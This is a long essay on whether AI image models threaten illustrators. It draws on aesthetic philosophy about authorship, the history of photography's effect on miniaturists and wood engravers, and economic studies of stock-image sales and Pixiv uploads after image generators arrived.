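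Nadia had to get the weight of a sleeping head right and decide what to leave out before her father woke up. The plotter's sheet has the same lines, but nobody solved those problems in making it. The engineers who built the model achieved something remarkable, but of a different kind, and the stranger only typed a sentence. The philosopher Kendall Walton remarked to Dutton that making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement if God is all-powerful, and that the speeded-up recording was likewise "too easy to be impressive". Many people feel the same about a picture that took a few seconds to make.

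Dutton also borrowed an example from John Dewey, in which someone enjoys an object as a primitive carving, then learns that it is a natural accident. The object can still be jagged or fragile, but it can no longer be witty. Similarly, a viewer might call both Nadia's drawing and the plotter's restrained, then stop using the word for the plotter's after learning where it came from.

Artists can accept this argument and still use image models. Dutton expected new tools to change what counts as an achievement. If engineers routinely adjusted the tempo, critics would start to praise good tempo-engineering, and he had no objection to that. He objected to misleading the audience, which an artist can do even with work that is entirely her own. A musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed last month has written every note, but he has misled his audience. An illustrator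 who sells a generated picture as hand-drawn misleads her buyers in much the same way, however long she spent on the prompt.

Smith is fictional, and only experiments, such as those that put different labels on the same picture, can show how many real viewers respond as he does. Dutton didn't think this mattered, because he took human achievement to be part of the concept of art. He may be right about the concept, but a buyer who wants something blue to hang over the sofa can still decide that she doesn't need art in Dutton's sense and won't pay for it.

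Lessing agreed that something was wrong with van Meegeren's fakes, and thought it was their lack of originality. Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting, and somebody who repeated it in the 1930s discovered nothing. Lessing thought this affected a fake's place in the history of art but not its beauty.

A buyer who cares about originality may have no reason to prefer Nadia's picture to the model's. If she drew her father in a conventional academic manner, her picture is about as original as the model's, however hard it was to make. Suppose instead that she had invented a new way of drawing and the model's developer had trained it on her pictures. Then the model's picture would be derivative and hers wouldn't, but a picture by a student who had copied her style by hand would be derivative too. So originality is a reason to prefer artists who did something first, but not a reason to prefer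 people to models in general. It doesn't help competent illustrators whose work resembles that of many others.

### What a picture communicates

Arthur Danto's *The Artworld* (1964) describes two works that differ even though neither is harder to make or more original than the other. Two painters decorate facing walls of a science library, each with one black horizontal line on a white ground. In the fresco titled *Newton's First Law*, the line is the path of a particle travelling forever through empty space, shown as the white area. In *Newton's Third Law*, the white area is two solid bodies, one pressing down and the other pressing up, and the line is the edge where they meet.

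Danto imagines a plain-speaking philistine, Testadura, who protests that all he sees is paint. Danto agrees that there is nothing else to see. The frescoes are different works because their painters identified what is in them differently, and these identifications make sense only to people who know some art theory and history. Danto called this shared background an artworld.

Looking closely at the two drawings would not reveal that Nadia drew her father and the model drew nobody in particular, but this difference changes what there is to understand. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) makes a related point about language in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*. ChatGPT can easily be made to produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it is not happy to see anyone. When Nadia shows her brother the drawing, she is telling him that she sat there and that this is how their father looked.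 Shaw similarly writes that the value of art lies partly in expressing shared experience and preserving memory.

A person can also communicate with a picture that a model made. Suppose the stranger had lost his own father, had no photograph from the last weeks, and had spent all night on prompts until one of the old men looked right. If he sends that picture to his sister, he is telling her something true and personal, though he couldn't have drawn it himself.

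Danto's argument also allows a generated picture to be art. He accepted that an artist could turn an ordinary supermarket carton into a work of art by exhibiting it, provided the artworld was ready for such a thing. A generated picture can hardly have a weaker claim than a carton. His argument distinguishes a picture that somebody means something by from one that nobody does, and an artist can mean something by a picture however it was made.

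### A recognised name

Some buyers pay mainly for a name. If Nadia is famous, a dealer can sell her drawing at a high price to someone who has no feelings about its subject. If nobody has heard of her, very few people will pay for it, even though it is just as much her achievement and still shows her father. She is an author from her first drawing, but a reputation may take her twenty years to build, if she gets one at all. Shaw's argument is therefore most reassuring for artists who are already established.

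The name attached to a work doesn't have to be a person's. Kedefors (2026), in *Art Basel Hong Kong featured an AI and digital art exhibit*, reports that an "autonomous AI artist" called Botto sold a work, *Err Hold*, at auction for more than $333,000. The artist Mario Klingemann devised Botto, and a community of members votes on which of its pictures to release. So buyers can base the price on a history and a track record, even though no individual conceived the picture as Nadia conceived hers. One sale is little evidence of wider demand, but it suggests that a machine can be given a name more easily than an achievement or the experience of losing a father.

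### How much a prompt decides

Chiang's main argument is that art results from making a lot of choices, most of which a prompt leaves to the model. By his estimate, a ten-thousand-word short story takes about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. He adds that the many small choices people make while carrying out an idea matter as much as the few large ones they make in conceiving it. A drawing has no words to count, but Nadia decided the weight and direction of each line, while the stranger decided on an old man, a chair and a pencil.

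Several critics replied to Chiang within days. Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, thought that AI art was real but not revolutionary. The literary critic Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry. Chiang thought the nature of the technology ruled out good work, but Oliver thought the reason was still a mystery. Another reply, *AI can’t make art only you can*, points out that judging art by the number of choices it involves would once have ruled out photography. A painter might need 500 hours for a landscape that a photographer gets with a click. The reply treats AI like a camera, which can't make art itself but which a person can use to make art.

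The comparison with photography is a good reply to the argument that judges authorship simply by counting choices. But the photographer who clicked once also chose where to stand and when to arrive, and those choices settled most of what matters in the picture. Prompts vary greatly in how much they settle.

People who use image models also choose among the results, which is a possible objection to Chiang's argument, but selection alone adds few decisions. Picking the best of 1,000 pictures is equivalent to about ten yes-or-no decisions, since halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one, and users can pick only from what the model offers. Repeated revision adds much more. Chiang mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, revising as he went, to arrive at 20 for a gallery exhibition.

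Chiang also concedes that if a writing program needed a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce the novel its user had in mind, the user might deserve to be called the author. He doubts that companies want to build such a program, because the selling point of generative AI is that people get out far more than they put in. That doubt has not held up for pictures. Users can now circle one vase in a kitchen and change only that, so an artist who wants to make hundreds of small decisions can do so, though someone in a hurry can still take the first result.

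A prompt is also much like a brief. A client who sends an illustrator a hundred words makes about as many choices as Chiang's prompter, and nobody calls the client the artist. If the client types those words into a model instead, the client contributes no more than before, and no one chooses most of the details that the illustrator would have chosen.

### Artists who have others make their work

Chiang's emphasis on small choices is hard to reconcile with artists who leave those choices to other people. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* of 1964 are plywood boxes painted to look like supermarket cartons, and Danto put their price at about two thousand times that of the real cartons. Danto noted that the boxes were handmade but thought this didn't matter, because the difference between art and a carton "cannot consist in craft". Warhol also didn't do all the handwork himself, since carpenters built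 the boxes and assistants helped to screen-print the labels.

From 1968, Sol LeWitt made wall drawings by writing instructions for other people to carry out. The full instructions for one are: "Vertical lines, not straight, not touching, covering the wall evenly." The people who draw it have to decide where each line wobbles. Teams have continued to make his wall drawings since his death in 2007. The instructions work rather like a musical score in Goodman's account, but buyers still want an original of some kind, so an owner needs the certificate that came with the work.

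Jeff Koons, by contrast, leaves his assistants as little freedom as he can. At its height his studio employed more than a hundred people, and its painters followed detailed maps of numbered colours so that the work wouldn't show anyone's individual touch.

The practice is old. Goodman mentions that Hans Holbein drew his woodcuts on the block and usually left the cutting to a specialist, Hans Lützelburger. A genuine print has to come from the right block, but Holbein did not have to cut the block or print from it himself.

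Collectors and museums accept all of these as the work of the named artist, so authorship can't require the artist to make the work himself. It doesn't require control over every detail either, since LeWitt didn't have that. But each of these artists conceived the work, accepted the result as his own and answered for it in public.

An artist can do all of that with an image model. According to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025), the artists in Christie's AI auction that year did much more than type prompts, working repeatedly with their data, refining models and shaping the final result. Few people in the field work this way. Shaw cites a report that 22% of visual arts businesses in Britain use generative AI, compared with 51% across the creative sector. But she expects most future art to involve both people and AI, and thinks human and machine authorship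 will become harder to tell apart.

Studio assistants such as LeWitt's draughtspeople, unlike image models, know what they are deciding, and anyone who dislikes a particular wobble in a line can ask the person who drew it. When a model sets the angle of a sleeping man's head, nobody has decided on that angle unless the artist looks at it and chooses to keep it. An artist who inspects and revises a generated picture can therefore answer for it much better than one who accepts whatever the model produces.

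When an artist delegates the making of a work, a market that values authorship can protect the artist but leave the people who make the work as exposed as illustrators of instruction leaflets. If Koons replaced his painters with machines, the painters would lose their jobs, but his collectors might well go on paying, because they were never paying for the painters' authorship.

### Illustrators are authors too

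Some philosophers have written as though fine artists sell authorship and illustrators sell output. Danto, for example, mentions paintings that narrowly escaped "demotion to mere illustrations". He also compares one of Roy Lichtenstein's paintings of comic-strip panels, which were ten or twelve feet high, with a panel from the newspaper strip *Steve Canyon*. He says the two would look the same in photographs, but the scale makes the painting a new thing.

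Milton Caniff, who created *Steve Canyon*, was an author by almost any standard, though Danto doesn't name him. He gave up an earlier hit, *Terry and the Pirates*, because he didn't own it, and started *Steve Canyon* in 1947 on terms that gave him the rights. Readers followed the strip because it was his. Like Koons, he left much of the drawing to an assistant, Dick Rockwell, and remained the strip's author.

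Work made to a brief can still be an artistic achievement. One of Dutton's examples is a painter who has to give some unity to a family portrait after the duke insists on including his favourite hunting dogs. Illustrators face similar demands from clients. An editorial illustrator who finds a single image for a dull article on pension reform has solved the same sort of problem, and a children's illustrator can communicate as much in a picture book as a painter can on a canvas.

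Plenty of gallery and decorative art is routine. A hotel that orders 200 abstract canvases to match its carpets is buying output, even if somebody painted and signed every one. Illustration and fine art therefore both include routine production as well as work valued for its authorship, and a single illustrator may do both in a week. She might draw the assembly instructions for a wardrobe on Monday and a magazine cover on Thursday. She is the author of both, but only the magazine is paying for her authorship, because its editor wanted the cover from her and nobody else.

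Likewise, the brewery would pay extra for her authorship only if its customers cared who drew the label. So Shaw can be right about collectors even if the Association of Illustrators is right about clients who have stopped commissioning work.

Some illustrators who still have work are also losing authorship of it. An illustrator hired to correct the hands in a client's AI image is much like one of Koons's painters, because she is paid for her skill but makes few of the decisions. She may lose even this work when a newer model can draw hands correctly.

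## The case that cheaper images create more work for artists

An illustrator who loses commissions to image models could still gain work overall if cheaper pictures made people want many more of them and some of the new work went to her. People who expect this often point to photography. Lady Elizabeth Eastlake made much the same argument in *Photography* (1857). She wrote that where ten "self-styled artists" had once scraped a living from bad miniatures, which were small painted portraits, ten times that number now earned their bread by making photographic ones. Photographic studios also paid painters at least £1 a day to colour the prints. In her view, such improvements "always give more than they take". Eastlake was not a neutral observer, since her husband had been the first chairman of the Photographic Society.

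### How artists could gain

When pictures get cheaper, people find new uses for them. Eastlake described photographs in the detective's pocket and the convict's cell. No prison would have paid a miniaturist to paint every convict, so those photographs took no work from painters, and someone was paid to take them.

Cheap pictures can also make whole projects possible. Suppose a programmer wants to make a game with 300 painted backgrounds. At £200 each they would cost £60,000, so she gives up the idea. If an image model can make the backgrounds for almost nothing, she can go ahead and pay an artist £3,000 to design the characters. Nobody loses a commission, because the programmer would otherwise have dropped the game. But the artist gets this work only if the programmer doesn't use the model for the characters too.

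Artists can get more done by using image models themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which artists who used generative AI reported a 25% rise in creative productivity. But working faster doesn't always mean producing more. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that people who posted AI images on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, uploaded 2.2 works on each day they were active, compared with 1.2 for other artists, but were active on fewer days. The median AI creator had posted five works in total, and the median human artist had posted four.

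Optimists also expect the job to become more interesting. If a model does the rendering, the artist can spend more time deciding what the picture should be and choosing among versions. *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), a study of the games industry, found early press coverage that compared this role to an art director's. Artistic experience seems to help with this work. *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* describes experiments in which people rated pictures prompted by professional artists as more creative than pictures prompted by novices. However, pictures prompted by an AI ranked between the two, which is less encouraging for artists at the start of a career.

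Image models also allow people who never learned to draw, and disabled artists who cannot paint by hand, to make pictures. Some of them will earn money from it. They benefit even if established illustrators lose, and the new competition may cause part of that loss. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) warns that wider access may devalue professional artists' labour.

### When more pictures bring in more money

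In a made-up example, businesses in a city buy 1,000 illustrations a year at £200 each, spending £200,000. Image models then let illustrators work four times as fast, and competition brings the price down to £50. If the businesses now buy 5,000 illustrations a year, their spending rises by a quarter to £250,000. If they buy only 3,000, it falls by a quarter to £150,000, even though they are buying three times as many pictures as before. Spending stays the same if they buy 4,000.

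Economists call demand elastic when the extra sales outweigh the cut in price. Elasticity probably differs a lot between kinds of illustration. Cheaper pictures won't lead a publisher to put four times as many in a 32-page children's book, although it might publish more books. An online shop that used to have one banner could use a different one for every product.

The original illustrators could end up much poorer even in the market that grew to £250,000. If software companies took £10 of every £50, and newcomers made 3,000 of the 5,000 pictures, the software companies would receive £50,000, the newcomers £120,000 and the original illustrators £80,000, down from £200,000. The original illustrators would work half as many hours as before, for four-fifths of their old hourly pay. If the businesses made the pictures themselves, only the software companies would get any money.

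For artists on a salary, the gain from working faster may go to the employer. One of the Chinese digital painters in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) used to produce one game concept drawing a week, among the fastest rates in the company. With AI, the painter could make three a day, "but my salary has barely changed". Over a five-day week, that is fifteen times as many drawings, and a studio would have to need that many more to keep all its painters busy at that rate. If it needed only five times as many, it could dismiss two-thirds of its painters.

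### Adobe's evidence

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) is the most detailed recent research supporting the optimistic view. It describes "redistribution rather than replacement", in which AI helps with early ideas and final touches while people do more of the choosing, directing and dealing with clients. Adobe sells Photoshop and its own image models, so it has a clear interest in artists believing that AI is good for their careers.

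Adobe's main evidence on employment is a rise of 8% in American job advertisements for creative professionals, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. But the two counts are not comparable. Adobe took the first from the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but had to use a different supplier, Revelio Labs, for the second after Indeed changed its policy. If Revelio collects advertisements from more design studios, for example, the count could have risen even if the number of jobs did not.

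Adobe picked these advertisements from larger pools, which shrank from about 28,000 to 25,000. The share it classed as creative professional jobs rose from about 38% to 45%. Adobe interprets this as work moving back to specialists, but the change of supplier could also explain it.

Better figures on job advertisements would still leave out most illustrators, because they work on commission and seldom answer advertisements. Adobe gives separate figures for graphic designers, video editors, animators and photographers, among others, but none for illustrators.

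Adobe bases its claim that people's tasks are changing on interviews and a survey of 1,433 people in the United States and Britain, 606 of them professionals. Among the American professionals, 85% felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming. More than half of American photographers made substantial use of it to remove distracting backgrounds, but fewer than a quarter of American professionals used it in reviews with collaborators. These figures show where people use AI but not whether they now spend more time on reviews, and Adobe acknowledges that it has no direct measurements of how working time has changed.

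Some interviews support the optimists. One art director's team could use AI for mock-ups but not to generate people in a final advertisement, so somebody still had to make the finished picture. Other interviewees had less social media work because clients had begun to generate it themselves, which is substitution even if it mostly affects small jobs. Of the American professionals, 46% were likely to call AI a threat to their profession, although most of them liked using it.

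A companion survey, Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), found that people used AI at least as much for tasks they considered more creative as for less creative ones. This undermines the idea that AI takes over only the dull parts of the job. The survey covered nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan. They used AI most for finding references and brainstorming, which were also the tasks where they most agreed that AI lets people without training produce comparable work.

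Many people hope to enter the field. Adobe surveyed 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training for creative work, and 77% of those in America considered AI very important to their future careers. Adobe estimates that the United States has twelve million such people, about three times the number of existing professionals and creative students combined. If only a tenth of them entered the field, demand would have to grow by about 30% to keep the average person in it as busy as before.

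### Having the idea and making the picture

Adobe concludes that the scarce part of creative work is now judging which options are worth pursuing. *Latent-surrealism* (2026) similarly argues that when anyone can make pictures cheaply, their value comes from original ideas and no longer from craftsmanship.

*Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) critically examines this way of talking. The researchers ran 18 search queries about AI and art, narrowed 1,720 results down to 188 articles from 19 outlets, and added product descriptions from 19 companies. These texts repeatedly separated the idea for a work from the labour of making it, and presented the labour as something to get rid of. The software company Descript, for example, told its customers to "let your creativity flow, and make AI do the rest". Most of the views expressed were those of journalists and technology companies, and artists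 seldom appeared.

Clients pay many illustrators largely to make images rather than to come up with ideas. The promise that a model will free these illustrators to have ideas is reassuring only if somebody will pay for the ideas. Clients also have ideas of their own, and a client who sends an AI image with the brief has taken the art director's role that optimists promised to the illustrator. Making an image also produces ideas. The researchers point out that artists value accidents and exploration, even when they work with AI, and that companies tend to describe these as wasted time.

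The researchers selected and interpreted the articles themselves, and they acknowledge that another team might have read them differently. Their study is about how people describe creative work, so it can't show whether artists are getting more or less work.

### Portrait miniatures

Photography is old enough that we know what happened to the people it competed with. In the 1830s, anyone who wanted a portrait small enough to carry bought a painted miniature. In *The English Miniature*, Quennell (1982) mentions more than 200 of them, by some thirty artists, at the Royal Academy's exhibition in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. By 1870 the Academy was showing only 33.

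Eastlake was right that cheap portraits would create a large market. By Eastlake's count, the London directory listed only seven photographers for 1852 and 147 for 1857, an increase helped by the expiry of a patent. The directory left out humbler operators, who charged a shilling. According to Purple Motes' *rapid rise of commercial photography* (2008), the American census of 1860 recorded 3,154 photographers, slightly more than the number of editors.

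But her hundred new photographers may not have included any of the ten old miniaturists, and she did not say how many made the change. Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, writes that photography forced many miniaturists to make a living by tinting photographs. For the bad painters Eastlake had in mind, £1 a day may well have been a rise. The best stood to lose much more. J. J. Foster (1896), in *Art and Artists*, recalled a generation that had cheerfully paid a hundred guineas for a miniature by Sir William Ross, which a colourist on £1 a day would have taken 105 days to earn.

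Eastlake believed that customers had deserted the leading miniaturists only temporarily, but Ross, who died in 1860, said on his deathbed that "it was all up" with miniature painting. When another leading miniaturist, Robert Thorburn, died in the 1880s, The Times compared him to a hand-loom weaver after the arrival of new machinery. According to the Royal Collection Trust's *Queen Victoria (1819-1901)*, photography had damaged Kenneth MacLeay's business, but his career recovered after the Queen noticed his work in 1864.

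Miniature painting did revive. Enthusiasts founded a society for it in 1896, and Lester describes annual exhibitions of around 700 works, with prices of nearly £2,000 for a commission from a leading miniaturist and a few hundred pounds for many other pieces. But a miniaturist who was forty when Eastlake wrote her essay would have been seventy-nine by the society's first exhibition.

### Wood engravers and magazine illustrators

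For most of the nineteenth century, magazines relied on wood engravers to print drawings beside text. The engraver cut the drawing into a block of boxwood, removing everything that should stay white, and the printer placed the block on the press with the type. *The Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine* (Wagner, 1995) describes how young Americans who wanted to be painters chose engraving as the safer career. The United States had about 400 wood engravers in 1870, and the number was rising quickly. Hiram Merrill had heard that the trade was lucrative, and in 1882 he began a four-year apprenticeship at two dollars a week.

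At first photography made engravers better at their work. They could have a picture photographed onto the block instead of redrawn there, and keep the original beside them as they cut. From 1877 a group called the New School engraved lines and dots fine enough to imitate brush strokes and the grey tones of a photograph, and readers loved the results.

Publishers still had to pay for this skilled labour, and inventors wanted to avoid what Commonplace's *photography in engraving on wood* calls "the costly and intermediary engraver". Their solution was halftone, which turns a picture into tiny dots that a press can print. Stopping Time Art's *Wood Engraving Versus Metal Engraving* argues that wood engraving could still produce a wider range of tones, but that halftone was vastly cheaper. By the mid-1890s, less than ten years after Merrill finished his apprenticeship, photographic methods had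 replaced wood engraving in American publishing, and Wagner concludes that most engravers had to find another way to make a living.

British engravers fared no better. COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes* quotes the social researcher Charles Booth, who thought that no other occupation had suffered more from new inventions. The engraver Clemence Housman lost her job while her firm still owed her £100 in wages. She found work with publishers of fine books because she was exceptionally skilled and her brother designed books for one of them. In America, Timothy Cole, who was also unusually talented, went on engraving famous paintings until after 1910, but the amount of such luxury work was limited.

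Adobe's finding that most creative professionals like using AI is poor evidence about their jobs in ten years, because a tool that helps with one step of a job can later make the whole job unnecessary. In 1880, most engravers would probably have said that photography was good for their work, and they would have been right at the time.

Illustrators, whose drawings the engravers had been copying, did better at first. Halftone could reproduce a wash drawing without an engraver's interpretation. But it could also reproduce photographs, and it let periodicals print them in large numbers, according to NC State University's *History of Periodical Illustration*. Over the following decades, editors and advertisers gave photographers much of the work that had gone to illustrators.

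The change was slow enough for many illustrators to have long careers. Norman Rockwell, for example, painted covers for the Saturday Evening Post from 1916 to 1963. But Rockwell was a star, so his success is weak evidence of what ordinary illustrators earned. Magazines also lost advertising to television after the Second World War, so photography wasn't the only reason illustrators lost work.

### Painting after the camera

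Painting survived photography, and many painters used the new medium. The Eclectic Light Company's *Painting and Photography* (2025) cites the wide-angle views of Gustave Caillebotte, who was among the first established painters to experiment with photography, and Thomas Eakins's use of photographs as aids. Fine Books & Collections' *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* argues that once photographs could imitate nature so accurately, artists explored what else painting could do, and gives Claude Monet's *Impression, Sunrise* as an example. Photography eventually became a fine art too, and in 1910 a gallery in Buffalo bought fifteen photographs for its collection.

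This is good evidence that image models won't end art, but much weaker evidence about artists' incomes. Monet was born in 1840, a year after Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public, and never had a portrait business to lose. According to the same magazine article, most portrait painters ended up colouring photographs. Histories of art tend to follow the people who flourished under the new conditions and leave out those who gave up painting.

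### How image models differ from cameras

In 1857 someone who wanted a photograph usually had to pay a photographer, because taking one required equipment, chemicals and practice, so cheap portraits created many jobs. Kodak didn't start selling a simple camera, with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest", until 1888. Image models had no similar period when customers needed a specialist. A café owner can get a picture for the menu by typing a description, so demand for pictures can grow enormously without creating work for the people who make them. Businesses may still hire people to use the models well, but they have much less need to than people in 1857 had to hire a photographer.

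A camera also needs a physical subject. Photographers could take over portraits, but they couldn't photograph the dragon in a children's story, and painters could move towards work that cameras did badly. An image model can produce a picture of the dragon, in watercolour or with Impressionist brushwork. An illustrator can still invent a style that no model has learned, but once she has published enough pictures in it, developers can train the next model on them.

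Artists also have less time to adjust than wood engravers did. More than fifty years passed between Daguerre's announcement and the end of commercial wood engraving. In about four years, the length of Merrill's apprenticeship, image models went from producing gibberish lettering to keeping characters consistent across a set of pictures.

Image models can make a much wider range of pictures than a camera can, so they may create more new uses for pictures than photography did. Few people in 1839, when photography was new, would have predicted that detectives would carry photographs. An optimist can reasonably say that the most important new markets for pictures don't exist yet, though that is little help to an illustrator who needs income next year.

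Finally, developers train image models on artists' own work. Early photographers copied pictures too, and Eastlake mentions that the inventor Nicéphore Niépce used his process mainly to reproduce engravings. But a camera would work even if nobody had ever painted anything, while an image model has to learn from existing pictures.

*What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) analysed 72,980 prompts for the image model Stable Diffusion and found that the artists people named were mostly living professionals who often posted on the website ArtStation. The site encourages artists to describe their pictures in detail for people with disabilities, which also made the pictures especially useful for training. AI images made with these artists' names in the prompts then began to overshadow the artists' own work in search results. The paper suggests paying artists according to how often their names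 appear in prompts, much as streaming services pay musicians, but notes that this would miss artists whose work influences a picture but who aren't named in the prompt.

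## Whether buyers switch to AI images

In four studies, economists have compared online platforms before and after AI images arrived in 2022. Their findings bear on how many of today's buyers will take an AI image in place of an artist's work, which the history of photography can't settle. The studies use sales on a stock-image site, orders on a Chinese site where clients hire artists, and artists' uploads to Pixiv and DeviantArt, two art-sharing sites. All four use difference-in-differences, so their results depend heavily on the choice of comparison group.

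### A stock library that let AI images in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies an unnamed stock library with nearly half a billion pictures and videos. Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures. The library charges the same for every picture and gives the seller a third of the price, or about $1 a picture if the customer pays $30 a month for ten. In December 2022 it announced it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the rule took effect six months later. Sellers who hid their use of AI could lose their account and every picture in it.

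For legal reasons, the library banned AI images that show real brands or illustrate the news. A search for "Starbucks" therefore returns mostly human-made pictures before and after the change, while a search for "tennis ball" can return AI images after it. Both searches happen on the same website, so a recession or a redesign should affect both. Goldberg and Lam used 395 brand keywords as the comparison group for more than 1,400 others. They attributed to AI any change in the others that the brand keywords didn't share.

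They reported that total sales rose by 39% and the number of new images a month by 78%, while the number of people uploading human-made pictures fell by about 23%. Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg on sellers: "if you were not as competitive before GenAI, you're being squeezed out".

The two rises imply that the average picture now sells less often. If, for example, the library used to add 100 pictures and make 100 sales a month, it would now add 178 and make 139 sales, or 0.78 sales per picture, a fall of 22%. Because the price is fixed, someone who uploads as many pictures as before, and whose pictures sell at the average rate, would earn 22% less.

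The real fall is probably larger, because the published percentages are too low. Economists often estimate percentage changes from natural logarithms. If the logarithm of sales rises by *b*, sales are multiplied by *e*^*b*, where *e* is about 2.718. When *b* is small, it is close to the percentage change, so a *b* of 0.05 means a rise of 5.1%. But the published 39% and 78% are values of *b*, 0.39 and 0.786, which mean rises of about 48% and 119%. Goldberg and Lam give the 119% figure later in the paper. With the corrected figures, the average new picture sells about a third less often.

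The best evidence that buyers are switching comes from sales of human-made pictures. Uploads of these pictures fell by 20%, but their sales fell by 32%, so sales per picture fell by about 15%. If buyers had ignored the AI images, the remaining human pictures should have sold at least as well as before, because they had fewer human competitors. Their quality had also risen slightly, according to Goldberg and Lam's estimate, which was based on the kinds of picture that had sold before the change.

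### How many AI sales replaced human ones?

Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when, so in their main estimate they assumed that every sold picture sold in its first month. When they spread the sales over later months, total sales rose by only 13%. When they compared only keywords with similar sales, uploads and numbers of sellers before the change, the rise was 26%. The abstract of a revised version, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), reports a rise of 82%.

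The rough calculation in the table starts from 100 sales that the library would have made without AI, and assumes that an AI image replaced every lost sale of a human-made image.

| Estimate | Total sales | Human-made pictures | AI images | Share of AI sales that replaced human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, main estimate | 148 | 68 | 80 | 40% |
| 2025, sales spread over later months | 113 | 66 | 47 | about 70% |
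| 2025, similar keywords only | 126 | 62 | 64 | about 60% |
| 2026 revision | 182 | 72 | 110 | 25% |

These are averages over many keywords, so adding or subtracting them gives only approximate results. Some human sales also disappeared because artists stopped uploading, rather than because buyers preferred AI images. Still, the loss of human sales stays between 28% and 38%, while the growth in total sales ranges from 13% to 82%. The evidence that human sellers lost sales is therefore much firmer than the evidence on how much the market grew.

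The brand keywords are a reasonable but imperfect comparison. Before the change, 82% of new pictures under brand keywords eventually sold, compared with 24% under the others, so the two markets were very different. Uploads and sales in the two groups had moved together in earlier months, which supports the comparison. But a photographer who gave up on tennis balls might have started photographing shop fronts, which would raise brand uploads and exaggerate the decline elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam checked for this by giving more weight to the brand keywords whose pictures least resembled those under the other keywords, and got broadly similar results.

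The 23% is the fall in the number of people who upload human-made pictures in a given month, so a photographer who switched entirely to AI counts as having left. The number of these uploaders had already fallen by about 16% between the library's announcement and the date the rule took effect. Those sellers left before the new competition arrived, perhaps because they expected it or objected to the policy.

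The effects varied by subject. The library requires signed permission for pictures of recognisable people, which makes AI pictures of people legally problematic. Human-made uploads fell by 17% for keywords that mainly concern people and by 23% for the rest. Goldberg and Lam warn that niche subjects are especially at risk, but their estimates are mixed. Sales of human-made pictures fell by 23% for the smaller keywords and 38% for the larger ones, but the share of new human-made pictures that sold fell more for the smaller keywords.

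The study's biggest limitation for illustrators is that it pools photographs, drawings and paintings. Illustrators may have done much better or worse than photographers.

### Fan art on Pixiv

Unlike people who buy stock images, many users of Pixiv, a site that specialises in anime and manga styles, follow particular artists. Much of the work is fan art of characters such as Pikachu. Viewing it is free, but artists can earn money from followers by selling subscriptions, printed books or drawings on request. On 3 October 2022, an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at anime pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI images, compared with 4% of new comics.

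*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, who had all posted before the launch. The models of 2022 could draw a character well but couldn't draw the same one twice. When the researchers gave NovelAI the same prompt twice, for a character in a business suit playing a guitar, the fittings on the guitar and the buttons on the shirt changed. Such changes would look like mistakes from one comic panel to the next, but they wouldn't matter in a single illustration.

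After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The average illustrator had been posting about 1.6 pictures a month, so that is one picture fewer every six months. The most productive 1%, who had posted at least twelve a month, posted about 15% less, or roughly two fewer pictures a month. The least productive half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

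Most of these illustrators were not making a living on Pixiv. Only 2.3% of them had linked to a payment site in more than half of their posts. That group's uploads fell by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators. Kim and colleagues conclude that the effect was larger for people with money at stake.

Their estimates don't really support this conclusion. The 14.3% compares illustrators who sell their work with comic artists who sell theirs, and those comic artists became more active. If uploads by comic artists who weren't selling are set at 100, the figure is about 91 for illustrators who weren't selling, 112 for comic artists who were, and 96 for illustrators who were. The last figure is 14.3% below 112 but higher than 91, so illustrators who sold their work kept up their posting better than those who didn't. They may still have missed out on whatever made the comic artists who sold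 work more active, but the data don't show that they cut back more than illustrators who weren't selling.

### Where the viewers went

Bookmarks are closer to evidence about demand than uploads, which measure what artists did. Viewers bookmark pictures to save them in a personal collection. Kim and colleagues had the date of every bookmark and found that, after the launch, each illustration received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer new bookmarks relative to comics.

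Part of the reason is probably the number of new pictures. Newcomers who mainly posted AI illustrations uploaded about fifteen a month, roughly ten times as many as the existing illustrators. Viewers didn't ignore them. In the first few months after posting, AI illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month and human ones about 75. (The AI illustrations in this comparison came from artists who had been on the site before the launch, so they may not be typical.)

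The comparison with comics might exaggerate the loss. If viewers grew tired of AI illustrations and read comics instead, the method would count the comics' gain as an extra loss for illustrators. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had also begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair in August.

A second comparison, between characters from different franchises, is less affected by this problem. For each of 56 franchises, and for original work, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. The video game Genshin Impact had the highest ratio, while the manga Jujutsu Kaisen had almost no AI images. The estimates imply that in a franchise that gained one AI image for every two illustrations people used to post, bookmarks fell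 about 45% further than in a franchise with no AI images, while uploads fell only about 7% further.

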